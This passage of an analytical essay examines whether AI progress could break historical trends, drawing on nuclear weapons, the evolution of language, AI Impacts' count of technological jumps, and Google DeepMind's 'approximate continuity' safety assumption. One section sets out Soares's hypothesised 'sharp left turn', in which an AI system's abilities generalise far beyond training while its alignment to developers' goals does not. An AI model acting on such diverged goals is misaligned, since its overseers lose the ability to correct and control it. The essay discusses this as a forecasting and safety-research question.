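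Explosives are the clearest example of a broken trend. Engineers rate an explosive by the weight of TNT that would do the same work as one kilogram of it. Grace's *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020) reports that this figure rose from about 0.5 to 2 over roughly a thousand years, then reached about 4,500 with the first nuclear weapons in 1945. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that the jump equals around seven thousand years of progress at the earlier rate, or more than three thousand under other reasonable ways of drawing the old trend.

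AI Impacts found no clear gain in explosive power per dollar from the first atomic bombs. In 2014 dollars, TNT cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920. Each additional early atomic bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, or $111,000 if the cost of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that developed the bomb, is spread over the first nine bombs. The evidence is weak because the TNT price covers only the explosive material, not a finished bomb. Still, a break can show up in one measurement and not in another, and somebody who tracked the cost of explosive power might have seen nothing remarkable in 1945, when a single aircraft became able to destroy a city.

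The energy available partly explains the jump in explosive power per kilogram. Grace (2015), in *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, estimates that matter typically stores about a hundred thousand times more nuclear energy than chemical energy per kilogram, with a wide empty gap between the two. But a technology based on a more powerful principle can still start out only slightly better than the old one. Jet engines can drive a car much faster than piston engines can, yet the first jet cars to take the land speed record beat it only narrowly and then improved quickly. Grace suggests that nuclear weapons skipped this stage because a chain reaction needs a minimum quantity of material, the critical mass, so nobody could have started with a weak one. A reader objected that engineers later built very small nuclear weapons, including one equivalent to only ten tons of TNT, but even these were far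 more powerful than TNT per kilogram, which is the measure that matters for this trend.

### Twelve years from "moonshine" to the bomb

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, told a scientific meeting in Britain that people who expected to use atomic energy were "talking moonshine". Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986) quote in *Nuclear Fission* the qualification that is usually left out, "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge". He had good reason for his view, because Cockcroft and Walton's machine used far more energy than it produced. It released a lot of energy whenever a proton hit a nucleus, but very few protons did.

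Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, read about the speech in *The Times* and thought of a different method. Neutrons, which Rutherford's laboratory had discovered the year before, have no electric charge, so nuclei don't repel them. If a nucleus struck by one neutron released two, those two could strike further nuclei, and the reaction would sustain itself. *Anniversary* (Adams, 2013) dates the idea to 12 September, the day after the speech, whereas the BBC's *The man who dreamed of the atom bomb* dates it to early October. Either way, within weeks of the speech, someone had thought of a method that Rutherford had not taken into account. Szilard applied for a patent in March 1934, though he did not yet know which element would work.

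The missing discovery came at the end of 1938, when chemists in Berlin found that neutrons could split uranium. The first reactor ran in December 1942. The United States used two atomic bombs in August 1945, almost twelve years after Rutherford's speech but less than seven years after the discovery of fission.

People who followed the subject had known for decades roughly how large the effect could be. Badash and colleagues trace the discussion back to Frederick Soddy, a chemist who worked with Rutherford and in 1903 described the Earth as "a storehouse stuffed with explosives". In 1919 the engineer Charles Parsons told the same scientific association that radium held 2.5 million times as much energy as an equal weight of TNT. By the early 1920s, physicists could calculate the energy released in a nuclear reaction from the difference in mass between the starting materials and the products.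 They could have worked out that explosives would improve by several orders of magnitude if anyone learned to release this energy quickly. They could not have predicted this from a chart of past explosives, which climbed slowly from 0.5 to 2.

Knowing how much energy atoms could release did not help much in predicting when people would be able to use it. In 1900 one chemist wondered whether radium would soon light bicycle lamps. In 1922 the physicist Francis Aston calculated that turning the hydrogen in a pint of water into helium would release enough energy to drive an ocean liner across the Atlantic and back. His physics was sound, but a century later no commercial power station ran on fusion. Rutherford made the opposite mistake when he told a friend not to worry about runaway atomic reactions, because if they were feasible one "should have happened long ago on this ancient planet".

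Badash and colleagues found that after the discovery of fission, nuclear physicists in 1939 quickly saw that a bomb might be possible but still thought of it as a job for the next generation. Enrico Fermi, who later built the first reactor, called a chain reaction a "remote possibility". When his colleague Isidor Rabi asked what that meant, Fermi said 10 percent, and Rabi replied that 10 percent was not remote. The exchange appears in *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, which argues that superhuman AI would be extremely dangerous.

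This story is limited evidence against expert dismissals in general, because people remember Rutherford's dismissal because events overturned it, and they rarely retell the many that were correct. But AI sceptics could repeat his specific mistake. He showed that one method would not work, and his audience took him to mean that the goal was out of reach. A proof that language models can't become generally intelligent would likewise leave open how soon somebody might find a different method that achieves general intelligence.

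### Signs of a break that forecasters can look for in AI

A revolution in theory is a weak sign that a technological trend is about to break. Grace counted about seventy twentieth-century advances on a list of basic science that seemed comparable to high-temperature superconductors, but she thought far fewer of them had immediately given people a new ability. Penicillin was also on the list, and her group found no discontinuity that it caused. The features of the technology itself are more informative, and Grace names four that may help explain the case of nuclear weapons.

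One is a **new physical phenomenon**, which gave engineers access to far more energy than chemical explosives could release. The equivalent in AI would be a learning method thousands of times more efficient than present ones. The human brain offers some evidence that such a method exists, because children learn to speak from a tiny fraction of the words that developers use to train a language model. Like Soddy's evidence from radium, this suggests that there is something large to find, without showing how to reach it or how long the search will take.

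Another is a **threshold**. A chain reaction dies out if each split nucleus causes, on average, less than one further split, and grows if it causes more than one. Recursive self-improvement could have a similar threshold, where AI's contribution starts to outpace the growing difficulty of research. Crossing it might change the rate of progress without producing an immediate jump. AI Impacts attributes the size of the jump in explosive power to the gap between chemical and nuclear energy, not directly to the chain reaction.

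Nuclear weapons were also understood late. By the time physicists realised that a bomb was possible, it was already worth building on an enormous scale, so there was no long period of small, cheap and disappointing versions. A new idea in AI could have a similarly sudden effect if it ran on existing chips, because developers could apply it at once with computing power they had bought for something else. If it needed new kinds of hardware or years of experiments, the trend would start to change before the idea had its full effect.

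The last feature is **sudden investment**. The Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, which Grace presumes was a sharp increase over earlier spending on explosives research. Spending on AI is already growing fast, and that growth is part of the trend forecasters extend. AI can't get a wartime rush of money from a low base because spending on it is already high, but investors could still withdraw their money suddenly.

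## The emergence of human language as a precedent

Critics of extrapolation also appeal to the evolution of language. *On the Evolving Biology of Language* reports that stone tools about three million years old come from a region of Kenya whose only known hominin (a species on the human side of the split from chimpanzees) had a brain of about 430 cubic centimetres, close to a chimpanzee's. *Homo erectus*, which came later, had about 1,000 cubic centimetres and better tools. Someone extrapolating from these figures could have correctly predicted larger brains and sharper stone tools, but would have had no reason to predict grammar, let alone writing, science or cities. By analogy, someone who tracks training compute and test scores today may be missing something just as large.

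Chae (2026), in *Emergence of Superintelligence from Collective Near-Critical Dynamics in Reentrant Neural Fields*, uses this precedent to challenge the usual picture of superintelligence as a faster and broader form of human thinking. Chae writes that human intelligence was "a qualitative transition", marked by symbolic language and large-scale coordination, and not just a more efficient form of ape intelligence. Chae's theory of such transitions is a mathematical model of idealised networks, so it adds no historical evidence.

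Language is a closer parallel to AI than relativity is, but nobody measured its emergence, and researchers still disagree about whether it was sudden.

### One mutation or several

The linguist Noam Chomsky and the computer scientist Robert Berwick have defended the most abrupt account of how language emerged. Their book *Why Only Us* (2016) reduces the core of grammar to one operation, Merge, which combines two items into a set. Merge can join "the" and "book", then join the result to "bought", and so on without limit. *Language evolution and complexity considerations* (Martins and Boeckx, 2019) summarises their case. On this account, a single mutation slightly rewired the brain and gave Merge to one individual or very few. Intermediate stages were impossible because "there can be no series of small steps that leads to infinite yield". The account also leaves too little time for several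 mutations, since it places the change in a short period before modern humans left Africa.

Martins and Boeckx reply that an operation can be simple to define and still need complicated machinery in the brain and many genes to build it. They know of no case in which a single mutation produced a new behaviour. The reasoning they reject would also imply that walking on two legs appeared all at once, because a partial version is hard to picture. A linguist's critique, *Minimalism in the Light of Biology*, adds that Merge combines properties that could be separate, such as joining items in pairs and applying the operation to its own results.

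Martins and Boeckx suggest that our ancestors may have first become able to join two separate items, and only later to reuse an item from inside a structure they had already built. Berwick and Chomsky (2019), in *All or nothing*, answer that plain pairing is simpler than either of these special forms, so putting the special forms first only makes the account more complicated. But they agree that an operation's formal simplicity doesn't settle how many evolutionary steps it took, and that many steps came before Merge. So even the best-known defenders of a sudden change believe that one decisive addition followed a long preparation.

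de Boer, Thompson and colleagues (2020), in *Evolutionary Dynamics Do Not Motivate a Single-Mutant Theory of Human Language*, tested the claim that one large mutation is more plausible than several smaller ones. They accepted Berwick and Chomsky's other assumptions and multiplied two probabilities: the chance that a mutation of a given size occurs at all, and the chance that it then spreads through the population instead of dying out with its first carriers. They measured a mutation's size by its selection coefficient *s*, the proportional increase in offspring. When *s* is 1, carriers have twice as many.

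For the chance of occurring, they used a result from extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large values. It implies that the sizes of beneficial mutations follow an exponential distribution, so each equal increase in size makes a mutation rarer by the same factor. They set the average advantage at 1/30. For the chance of spreading from a single carrier, their formula comes very close to this one unless the population is tiny or the advantage negligible:

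chance of spreading ≈ 1 − e<sup>−2*s*/(2 + *s*)</sup>

The two formulas give these values:

| Increase in offspring | Share of beneficial mutations at least this large | Chance of spreading |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 74% | 1% |
| 10% | 5% | 9% |
| 40% | 1 in 160,000 | 28% |
| 100% | 1 in 10 trillion | 49% |

A mutation that doubles the number of offspring is about five times as likely to spread as one that adds 10 percent, but mutations that large are about half a trillion times rarer, which far outweighs this advantage. De Boer and colleagues ran simulations for a population of 1,500, adding up random successful mutations until their combined advantage reached 1. A single mutation was almost never enough. With these settings the average successful mutation contributes about 0.065, so a typical run needs around fifteen, though nearly every run included at least one that contributed between 0.1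 and 0.4. Small mutations spread slowly, but several can spread at the same time, which weakens the argument that there was too little time for many small steps.

The estimate of 1/30 is uncertain because it rests on a small set of data from viruses. De Boer and colleagues chose a higher value than those data implied, to avoid a bias against large mutations. Even if the average advantage were 1/10, only one beneficial mutation in 22,000 would be big enough to double the number of offspring. A more serious limitation is that the model measures reproductive success, not linguistic ability. It does not rule out that a mutation that completed the capacity for grammar at first helped its carriers only slightly. The result is therefore strong evidence against one enormous leap in reproductive success, but weaker evidence against a sudden change in what people could do.

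### From the capacity for language to its effects

Genetics can also help date the capacity for language, because all human populations have full language and so the capacity probably existed before they first divided. *Linguistic capacity was present in the Homo sapiens population* (Miyagawa, DeSalle and colleagues, 2025) collects fifteen genetic studies of the earliest known division, which separated the ancestors of the Khoisan peoples of southern Africa from those of everyone else. The upper estimates in these studies range from 110,000 to 210,000 years ago and the lower ones from 53,000 to 178,000. The paper uses medians to put the split at about 135,000 years ago.

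That is the latest likely date for the capacity, which could be much older. The estimate depends on the capacity not having spread between populations after they divided, for instance through interbreeding. Dediu and Levinson (2013), in *On the antiquity of language*, argue that Neanderthals had something like modern language too, and that it goes back at least to the ancestor they shared with us about half a million years ago.

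Archaeologists find scattered signs of symbolic behaviour from earlier periods, but Miyagawa and colleagues say it became routine only after about 100,000 years ago. The evidence includes shell ornaments and ochre engraved with regular patterns. The team suggests that language triggered the change, while other archaeologists think modern behaviour built up gradually. If the team's dates are right, at least 35,000 years passed between the emergence of the capacity for language and its first widespread traces.

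The human brain shows little sign of a break from other primate brains. Herculano-Houzel, Manger and Kaas (2014) report in *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* that it has the mass expected of a primate brain with its number of neurons, and that the share of those neurons in the cerebral cortex, the brain's outer layer, is also as expected. Only the total number of neurons is remarkable; humans have about three times as many as gorillas and orangutans, according to a review, *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity*.

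Even the total number of neurons can mislead. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, counted 257 billion neurons in the brain of an African elephant, three times the human average. But 97.5 percent of them were in the cerebellum, possibly because of the elephant's specialised senses and movements, which leaves only about six billion for the rest of the brain. Ranking animals by total neurons would have put elephants far ahead of humans. Someone who knew how the number of neurons scales with brain size in primates could have predicted how many a primate brain of human size would contain, without knowing what its owner would do with them. Similarly, AI forecasters can predict a model's pretraining loss without knowing what the model will be able to do.

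If the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain, something else must explain much of the difference between what humans and other primates have achieved. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that the explanation is cumulative culture. People copy what earlier generations worked out, improve some of it and pass it on, until a community knows far more than any member could have discovered alone. On this account, each generation adds only a little, so the largest effects can come long after the biological change that made them possible.

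Cumulative culture also shows how a small change can have large effects. In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Richard Ngo cites work by Lewis and Laland on how accurately animals copy skills from one another. If each attempt at copying a skill succeeds with probability *p*, the average number of attempts up to and including the first failure is 1/(1 − *p*). That is ten attempts at 90 percent accuracy, twenty at 95 percent, and a hundred at 99 percent. A species whose copying improved slowly and steadily could therefore go quite quickly from losing most of its inventions to keeping them.

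### What the chimpanzee comparison implies for AI

Humans and chimpanzees separated only a few million years ago, and humans now dominate the planet. Yudkowsky has long cited this as evidence that AI could improve very suddenly. In his outline of *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he attributed most of the difference between modern humans and our small-brained ancestors to better "software" rather than brain size. In a 2021 discussion with Christiano, he estimated roughly that chimpanzees have at least 95 percent of our "brain tech" but less than 10 percent of our effect on the environment. Natural selection can add only a limited number of genes in a few million years, so some small change to a chimpanzee-like brain must make a huge range of skills possible. Our ancestors' brains adapted to chipping stone axes and outwitting one another, and the same kind of brain was later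 able to build nuclear reactors.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano had already offered a different explanation in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He argued that chimpanzees are bad at technology because natural selection was hardly favouring technological ability. Selection favours whatever helps an individual reproduce now, not skills that will only become useful many generations later. Passing on knowledge, for example, is enormously valuable to a group but did little for the teacher. Simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture could therefore have gone unused for a long time. Progress looked abrupt once selection did begin to favour such skills.

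AI developers try to make their systems useful throughout development. If general intelligence is useful, Christiano expects them to build it in as early as they can, while the rest of the system is still weak, and then improve it step by step. He expects this to be fast by ordinary standards. He calls a takeoff "slow" if the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Ngo points out that this is still much faster than any mainstream forecast.

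Yudkowsky replies that a reason why AI might develop differently from humans isn't evidence that it will develop smoothly. He calls Christiano's reasoning an argument from ignorance. In his view, the human case establishes that small changes can have enormous consequences, and developers could find such a change even if they weren't looking for it. He also denies that a system with 95 percent of the necessary parts will have about 95 percent of the effect. His example is a nuclear chain reaction, which grows instead of dying out when the average number of further splits caused by each split rises from 0.999 to 1.001.

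Christiano's argument depends on two claims, and Ngo doubts both. He gave 50 percent confidence to the claim that simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and only 30 percent to the claim that developers will continually pursue every simple but powerful improvement. AI researchers, for example, largely gave up on neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticized them in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. Developers also leave most of the detailed design to automatic training. They may train a system on tasks that are easy to measure and hope that broader abilities follow, and they could then miss an improvement for much the same reasons that natural selection did.

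Ngo adds that if new ideas can replace computing power, steady growth in computing power will smooth out the effects of ideas arriving irregularly. But if an idea makes computing power more productive, the later it comes, the bigger the jump it will cause, because developers will have more computing power to apply it to. Ngo thought AI had been moving towards this second situation.

Christiano has the better explanation of why the human record looks abrupt, and events since 2021 fit his description of the approach to human ability. He predicted that bad coding assistants would give way to slightly less bad ones, and so on. METR's time horizon rose fairly steadily over several years, which looks much more like gradual improvement than a single leap. But Yudkowsky said that his more confident claims concerned what happens after AI passes that stage, and a smooth approach doesn't rule out a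 later break.

### The sharp left turn

In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares (2022) uses the same comparison to predict what he calls a "sharp left turn". He expects that an AI system will at some point begin to apply its abilities far outside the situations it was trained in, and will quickly master fields such as physics and bioengineering. He doubts that its alignment, meaning its tendency to pursue the goals its developers intended, will carry over in the same way. In the human case, natural selection favoured people who had more surviving descendants, but people who understood this still invented contraception.

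Soares doesn't think a sharp left turn requires recursive self-improvement, because humans overtook other animals without redesigning their own brains. He also argues that humans broke earlier trends, since the animal records for airspeed, altitude and carrying capacity were "sharply kinked by this new species".

Quintin Pope (2023), in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, attributes the sudden rise in human abilities to a bottleneck peculiar to evolution. An animal learns all its life but passes on little besides its genes. Pope supposes that a brain makes two small adjustments a second, or about 1.2 billion over a twenty-year generation, in which there is only one round of genetic change. If culture preserves even one part in 10,000 of what people learn, it advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. On his account, human abilities took off when culture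 bypassed the bottleneck, and individual brains didn't need to improve suddenly.

AI developers put most of their computing power into one large training run instead of running billions of learning steps and then throwing the results away, so Pope sees no comparable untapped reserve. He accepts that progress could still become very fast if AI systems took over AI research or began gathering their own training data. He expects either change to be less abrupt than the human one, and says researchers can study both in existing systems without guessing from human prehistory.

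Pope's arithmetic is very rough, but his argument would hold even if it were far off, because the gap between learning and genetic change is so wide. His claim that ancestral brains improved smoothly is harder to check, because the neuron counts consistent with it come from living species. He may also be too quick to treat the bottleneck as irrelevant to AI. Developers usually freeze a model before they release it, so a lot of what one copy works out while solving a user's problem never reaches the others. If models could keep and share what they learned in use, they might improve faster than the record of separately trained models suggests. The gain would probably be much smaller than the human one, since models already learn from humanity's accumulated writing.

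Someone who accepts culture as the explanation can still call it a discontinuity. *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* describes culture as a new search process that biological evolution started by chance, and that runs in many brains at once and much faster than genetic change. On this description, each brain could have improved gradually while the process that produced new abilities changed completely. Forecasters who measured only individual AI models would have similar difficulty anticipating an important change in how models worked together.

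### How much one case can support

The human–chimpanzee comparison is a single case, and people chose it because the outcome was so dramatic. It is therefore no basis for estimating how often small improvements in intelligence have enormous effects. AI Impacts calculated the size of a jump in explosives from a measured trend, but no such trend exists here. Nobody recorded the abilities themselves, so researchers use brain volumes and stone tools as proxies.

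Whether there was a jump depends on what is measured. Human brains follow the same scaling rule as other primates' brains, and symbolic objects became common over tens of thousands of years. On altitude, the measure Soares uses, humans showed no improvement until the first balloon flights in 1783, at least 130,000 years after they had the capacity for language. *What role should evolutionary analogies play* makes a similar point about AI, where it can be hard to know which trajectory to watch and to tell a real break from noise. A forecaster who says that AI will or won't jump therefore has to specify the measure.

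The long delay before language had its full effects is a poor guide to how quickly AI will have its own. People had to invent writing, schools and laboratories before they could make full use of language, and they had to teach every child from the beginning. AI systems start with the results of that work, and a developer can copy a trained model in minutes. Laws, factories and slow institutions may still delay AI's effects, as Yudkowsky expects, but those delays have little in common with the ones our ancestors faced.

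The analogy mainly supports doubts about forecasts of AI's effects. Someone who had known three million years ago exactly how large brains would become, and when, would still have had no reason to expect cities. The analogy gives very little support to any particular date for advanced AI, early or late. Even if language models lack some ingredient as important as language was for our ape ancestors, we can't infer from human evolution how long developers will take to find it. Researchers still disagree about whether language is closer to 135,000 or 500,000 years old, despite having fossils, tools and whole genomes to study.

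## How often technological trends break, and how long-range forecasts have fared

Human language, nuclear weapons and high-temperature superconductors are famous because something dramatic happened. To estimate the chance of another break, we need to count how often trends broke across many technologies, including uneventful ones, and compare old forecasts with what followed.

### Counting the jumps

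AI Impacts made such a count. The group looked for developments that might have been sudden, such as Eli Whitney's cotton gin, found historical data on a relevant measure, and compared each new data point with the value that the earlier trend implied. Its worked example is a quantity that stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. A new development takes it to 800:

size of jump = (800 − 600) ÷ 2 − 5 = 95 years

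The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the advance came 95 years early.

The group called a jump large if it was worth at least a hundred years of progress, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point fell well outside any plausible continuation. Robustness was a subjective judgement. The group found 39 large jumps in 38 trends, but judged only 14 of them robust. Ten events produced all 14, since one event can break several trends.

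| Event | Measure | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | over 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | The same | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military load across the Atlantic | 351 |
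| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of bridge span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per kilogram | about 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military load across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| Ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Temperature of superconduction | 140 |

Grace connects only two of the ten events, the nuclear weapons and the superconductor, with a big change in basic science. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, apparently because its engineer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, thought it would be a good idea. The ship ran at a loss for years. The German army wanted the Paris Gun to frighten Parisians. The gun fired shells 25 miles into the air, when the previous known record was about one mile. Grace suspects that such a gun had been possible for some time but that nobody had wanted one, because it was inaccurate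 and carried a small payload.

Whether the telegraph counts as a break in the trend also depends on the measure. The 1858 transatlantic cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was still faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words, and the speed of sending long documents did not jump.

### What the rates imply

Twelve of the 38 trends AI Impacts studied, or 32 percent, had at least one large and robust jump. The trends averaged about 0.001 such jumps a year, and 1.4 percent of new data points were such jumps. AI Impacts chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so it describes its figures as a loose upper bound for similar technologies. It didn't try to estimate how often an arbitrary trend breaks.

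The two rates give very different answers when a forecaster applies them to the future:

chance of a jump in ten years = 1 − (1 − 0.001)<sup>10</sup> ≈ 1%

chance of a jump in twenty new data points = 1 − (1 − 0.014)<sup>20</sup> ≈ 25%

The two rates would agree only if a trend gained a new data point roughly every fourteen years. That is a reasonable pace for the tallest building in the world, but AI developers release record-breaking models several times a year. Neither rate applies easily to AI. The yearly rate gives a year in ancient Egypt the same weight as a year in which companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars on one technology. The rate per data point depends on how often researchers measure a trend, since measuring twice as often doubles the number of data points without any new discoveries. For a jump of that size, then, one percent is probably too low over a decade of AI,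 and 25 percent is surely too high over a couple of years of model releases.

AI Impacts counted only jumps equal to at least ten years of progress at the previous rate, a threshold that would exclude very large jumps in AI. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, so a ten-year jump would be a sudden ten-billion-fold gain. A hundred-year jump would multiply effective compute by 10<sup>100</sup>, far more than the roughly 10<sup>80</sup> atoms in the observable universe. An algorithm that made all existing chips a thousand times more productive would count as a three-year jump and wouldn't appear in the statistics. Neither would an overnight leap in METR's time horizon from one-hour to forty-hour tasks, which would astonish the field but equal only about three years of progress.

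The sample included two measures of AI. The ratings of the best chess programs showed no jump of more than ten years' progress between 1984 and 2018. AlexNet's score in image recognition showed no such jump either, but the group had only two earlier years of competition results to compare it with, so the result is weak evidence about whether a forecaster would have been surprised.

Whether a trend contains a jump can depend on which curve the historian fits to it. If progress is assumed to be linear or exponential, the size of the British navy's largest warships jumped more than ten years ahead of the trend eleven times on one measure and six times on another. If progress is assumed to follow a hyperbola, a curve that rises ever more steeply towards infinity at a fixed date, there were no such jumps, and the *Great Eastern*'s lead shrinks from 400 years to 11 or 13. Extending that hyperbola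 would have meant ships of unlimited size in the late 1860s, but Grace reports that nobody seems to have built anything larger than the *Great Eastern* for about forty years. Some forecasts of recursive self-improvement have the same mathematical form, which in this case fit past growth very well before a long pause.

### Breaks that the count leaves out

AI Impacts counted only sudden gains. A change of slope often matters more for long-range forecasts, because a jump moves the predicted date once while a new slope moves it further every year. Several of the trends the group studied changed slope. The number of books produced in western Europe doubled every 104 years before the printing press and every 43 years shortly after it. The airspeed record rose by 16 miles an hour a year before 1956 and by 129 a year from then on. The land speed record rose by 1.8 miles an hour a year before jet-propelled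 cars and by 164 a year with them. The first jet-propelled car to take the record beat the old one only narrowly, so a search for jumps alone would have missed the change when it began.

The study also gives no estimate of how often progress stalls. In about a hundred years, the Egyptians went from buildings of thirteen metres to a pyramid of 146.5 metres, and then nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years. A sceptic who says AI will stop advancing is predicting a similar stall.

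### Crossing a threshold

Two of the ten events have an explanation that forecasters can use. Until 1919 the fastest way across the Atlantic was by ship, and passenger liners had been getting gradually faster for about eighty years. Aeroplanes had also been getting faster since 1903, but they couldn't compete for the record until they could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane flew at about 30 miles an hour, a speed liners reached only around 1909. With enough range, it would have been about six years ahead of the trend in 1903, too little to count as a jump. When John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across in a modified bomber in 1919, they travelled at about four times the speed of the fastest liner. The record jumped because aeroplanes had been gaining speed for sixteen years before they had the range to cross.

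The missile is a purer example. A ballistic missile has no power for most of its flight, so like a thrown stone it must start fast if it is to go far. Ignoring air resistance and the curve of the Earth, and assuming a launch at 45 degrees, the angle that carries it furthest, its average speed over the ground is

speed = √(*gR*/2)

where *R* is the distance and *g* the acceleration due to gravity. For a distance of some 2,600 kilometres this comes to 3.6 kilometres a second, or about 7,000 knots, the figure that Grace gives for the shortest Atlantic crossing. The fastest aeroplane crossing on AI Impacts' list before the missile averaged 288 knots. So a missile that could cross the ocean at all had to beat the old record more than twenty times over. The Soviet R-7 did so in 1957, at around 10,000 knots.

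Grace points out that rocket speeds were rising faster than aeroplane speeds, and that the laws of motion determined how fast a rocket had to go to cross the Atlantic. Both trends held even as crossing speeds jumped, so a forecaster who followed them could have estimated when they would meet and predicted a leap at about that date. Someone who followed only crossing speeds would have had no warning.

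AI may have thresholds of this kind. Language models already write far faster than people and cover far more subjects, but for many jobs these advantages are of little use until the system is reliable enough to work without somebody checking each step. If a lack of reliability is what keeps AI from doing a job, years of improvement in speed and breadth could take effect within a short time once the system is reliable enough. A forecaster could track reliability directly, but nobody has an equation like the missile's for calculating how much reliability a particular job requires.

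### A safety plan that assumes approximate continuity

The frequency of jumps matters to AI developers' safety planning. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) describes how Google DeepMind intends to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. One of its five core assumptions is "approximate continuity", meaning that general AI capabilities will grow fairly smoothly, without large jumps, relative to the computation, data and research effort put in. Under this assumption, the company can test its safeguards on each generation of models and prepare for the next few steps, instead of for a system of unlimited ability that could appear at any moment.

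They can tolerate a sudden gain if it doesn't take a model from useless to reliable in one step, if such gains are rare enough to deal with using reasonable effort, and if each is confined to a narrow ability. When a gain is narrow, the model's weaknesses elsewhere would probably still stop it from carrying out a complicated plan.

Their main evidence from outside AI is a study by AI Impacts, which searched at length for jumps and found a modest number. They take this to mean that large jumps are rare where many people are working hard on a goal. They argue that when thousands of researchers work on a problem, it divides into many parts. If every part is necessary, progress is still limited by the others after a breakthrough in one. If the parts can replace one another, total progress is a sum of many contributions, which varies less than any one of them. Researchers also tend to make the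 easy discoveries first, which leaves fewer large ones for later.

One of AI Impacts' results supports this reasoning. The group sorted its measures by how closely they matched what people were trying to achieve. Eleven of the sixteen trends in a single product feature, such as the height of a building, had at least one large jump, robust or not, compared with none of the six trends in how well a product did its main job. Six trends is a very small sample, but AI developers are mostly aiming at general ability, which resembles the second group more than the first.

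Shah and colleagues also looked at AI, citing work by Owen that used models trained with a tenth of the computation to predict scores on broad collections of tests, with errors of up to 20 percentage points. Gadre and colleagues predicted the average score on 17 tasks to within one point, using a twentieth of the computation. An error of 20 points is large on a scale of 100, but still smaller than a jump from failure to mastery.

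They concede that a big enough paradigm shift could create a new set of problems with a different rate of progress. The historical frequencies might then not apply, and they say they would have to rethink their whole approach. A radically different training method within the present paradigm could also bring a sudden improvement, which they consider unlikely but don't rule out. They find arguments about thresholds the most convincing case for jumps. For instance, a model might gain several new abilities at once when it reaches some level of coherent reasoning. Chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out intermediate steps, began to help only in models above a certain size. They add that average scores with this method still rose smoothly with size, and that the threshold was the size at which it overtook the older way of prompting.

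They answer the general worry by arguing that other technologies also have thresholds but rarely jump, so crossing one is likely to have minimal effect. This conclusion is too quick, because thresholds explain at least two of the ten events behind AI Impacts' large and robust jumps, and Grace lists the critical mass of a nuclear weapon as a possible factor in a third. Most thresholds may cause no noticeable jump, but they are still one of the likelier reasons for a trend to break.

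The assumption is also deliberately weak, because it concerns progress for a given amount of input and places no limit on progress per year. Shah and colleagues think there is a significant chance of a large jump relative to the calendar if AI systems take over AI research. They would still count this as continuous, because research effort would have jumped too. That may be good enough for engineers who can use the same AI systems to speed up their safety work, but a forecast of a specific date could still be wrong.

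### How technology forecasts did over decades

Past forecasts test the objection more directly than past technologies do, because they include whatever mistakes forecasters make. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for studies that had checked large collections of forecasts made at least ten years ahead. He found a few, commissioned another, and concluded that he could learn very little from them about how far to rely on such forecasts.

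Many of the forecasts were too vague to score. A 1964 forecast said that by 2000 automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines", but it is unclear whether a chess computer would count, or a program that does well only on IQ tests. Other forecasts were precise but hard to check, because nobody had kept the necessary statistics. Forecasters also seldom said how confident they were, and being right half the time is a good result for someone who claimed to be 50 percent sure but a bad one for someone who claimed 90 percent. Above all, the studies rarely had a baseline, such as a poll of educated people or a simple extension of the trend, to show whether the questions were easy.

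The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran better-designed studies of political and economic forecasts. People often cite these studies as evidence that experts do no better than chance beyond about five years. Muehlhauser found that accuracy had declined towards chance, but by less than the claim had led him to expect. When Tetlock published in 2005, only a few of the ten-year forecasts and none of the 25-year ones had come due.

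In *The Year 2000* (1967), a famous work of professional futurism, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, reports that Richard Albright later had eight experts grade each forecast on a five-point scale. By the panel's average ratings, about 45 percent were accurate. Kahn and Wiener had said they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the list, which Muehlhauser reads as extreme overconfidence, though he admits that their wording leaves some doubt.

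The four best-rated forecasts on the list were about cheap worldwide communication, business computers, satellite broadcasting and lasers. The four worst included human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives. The list was far better than guesswork in some fields and very inaccurate in others. Most of the failed forecasts were of things that people still can't do or decided not to do.

### Fine or terrible?

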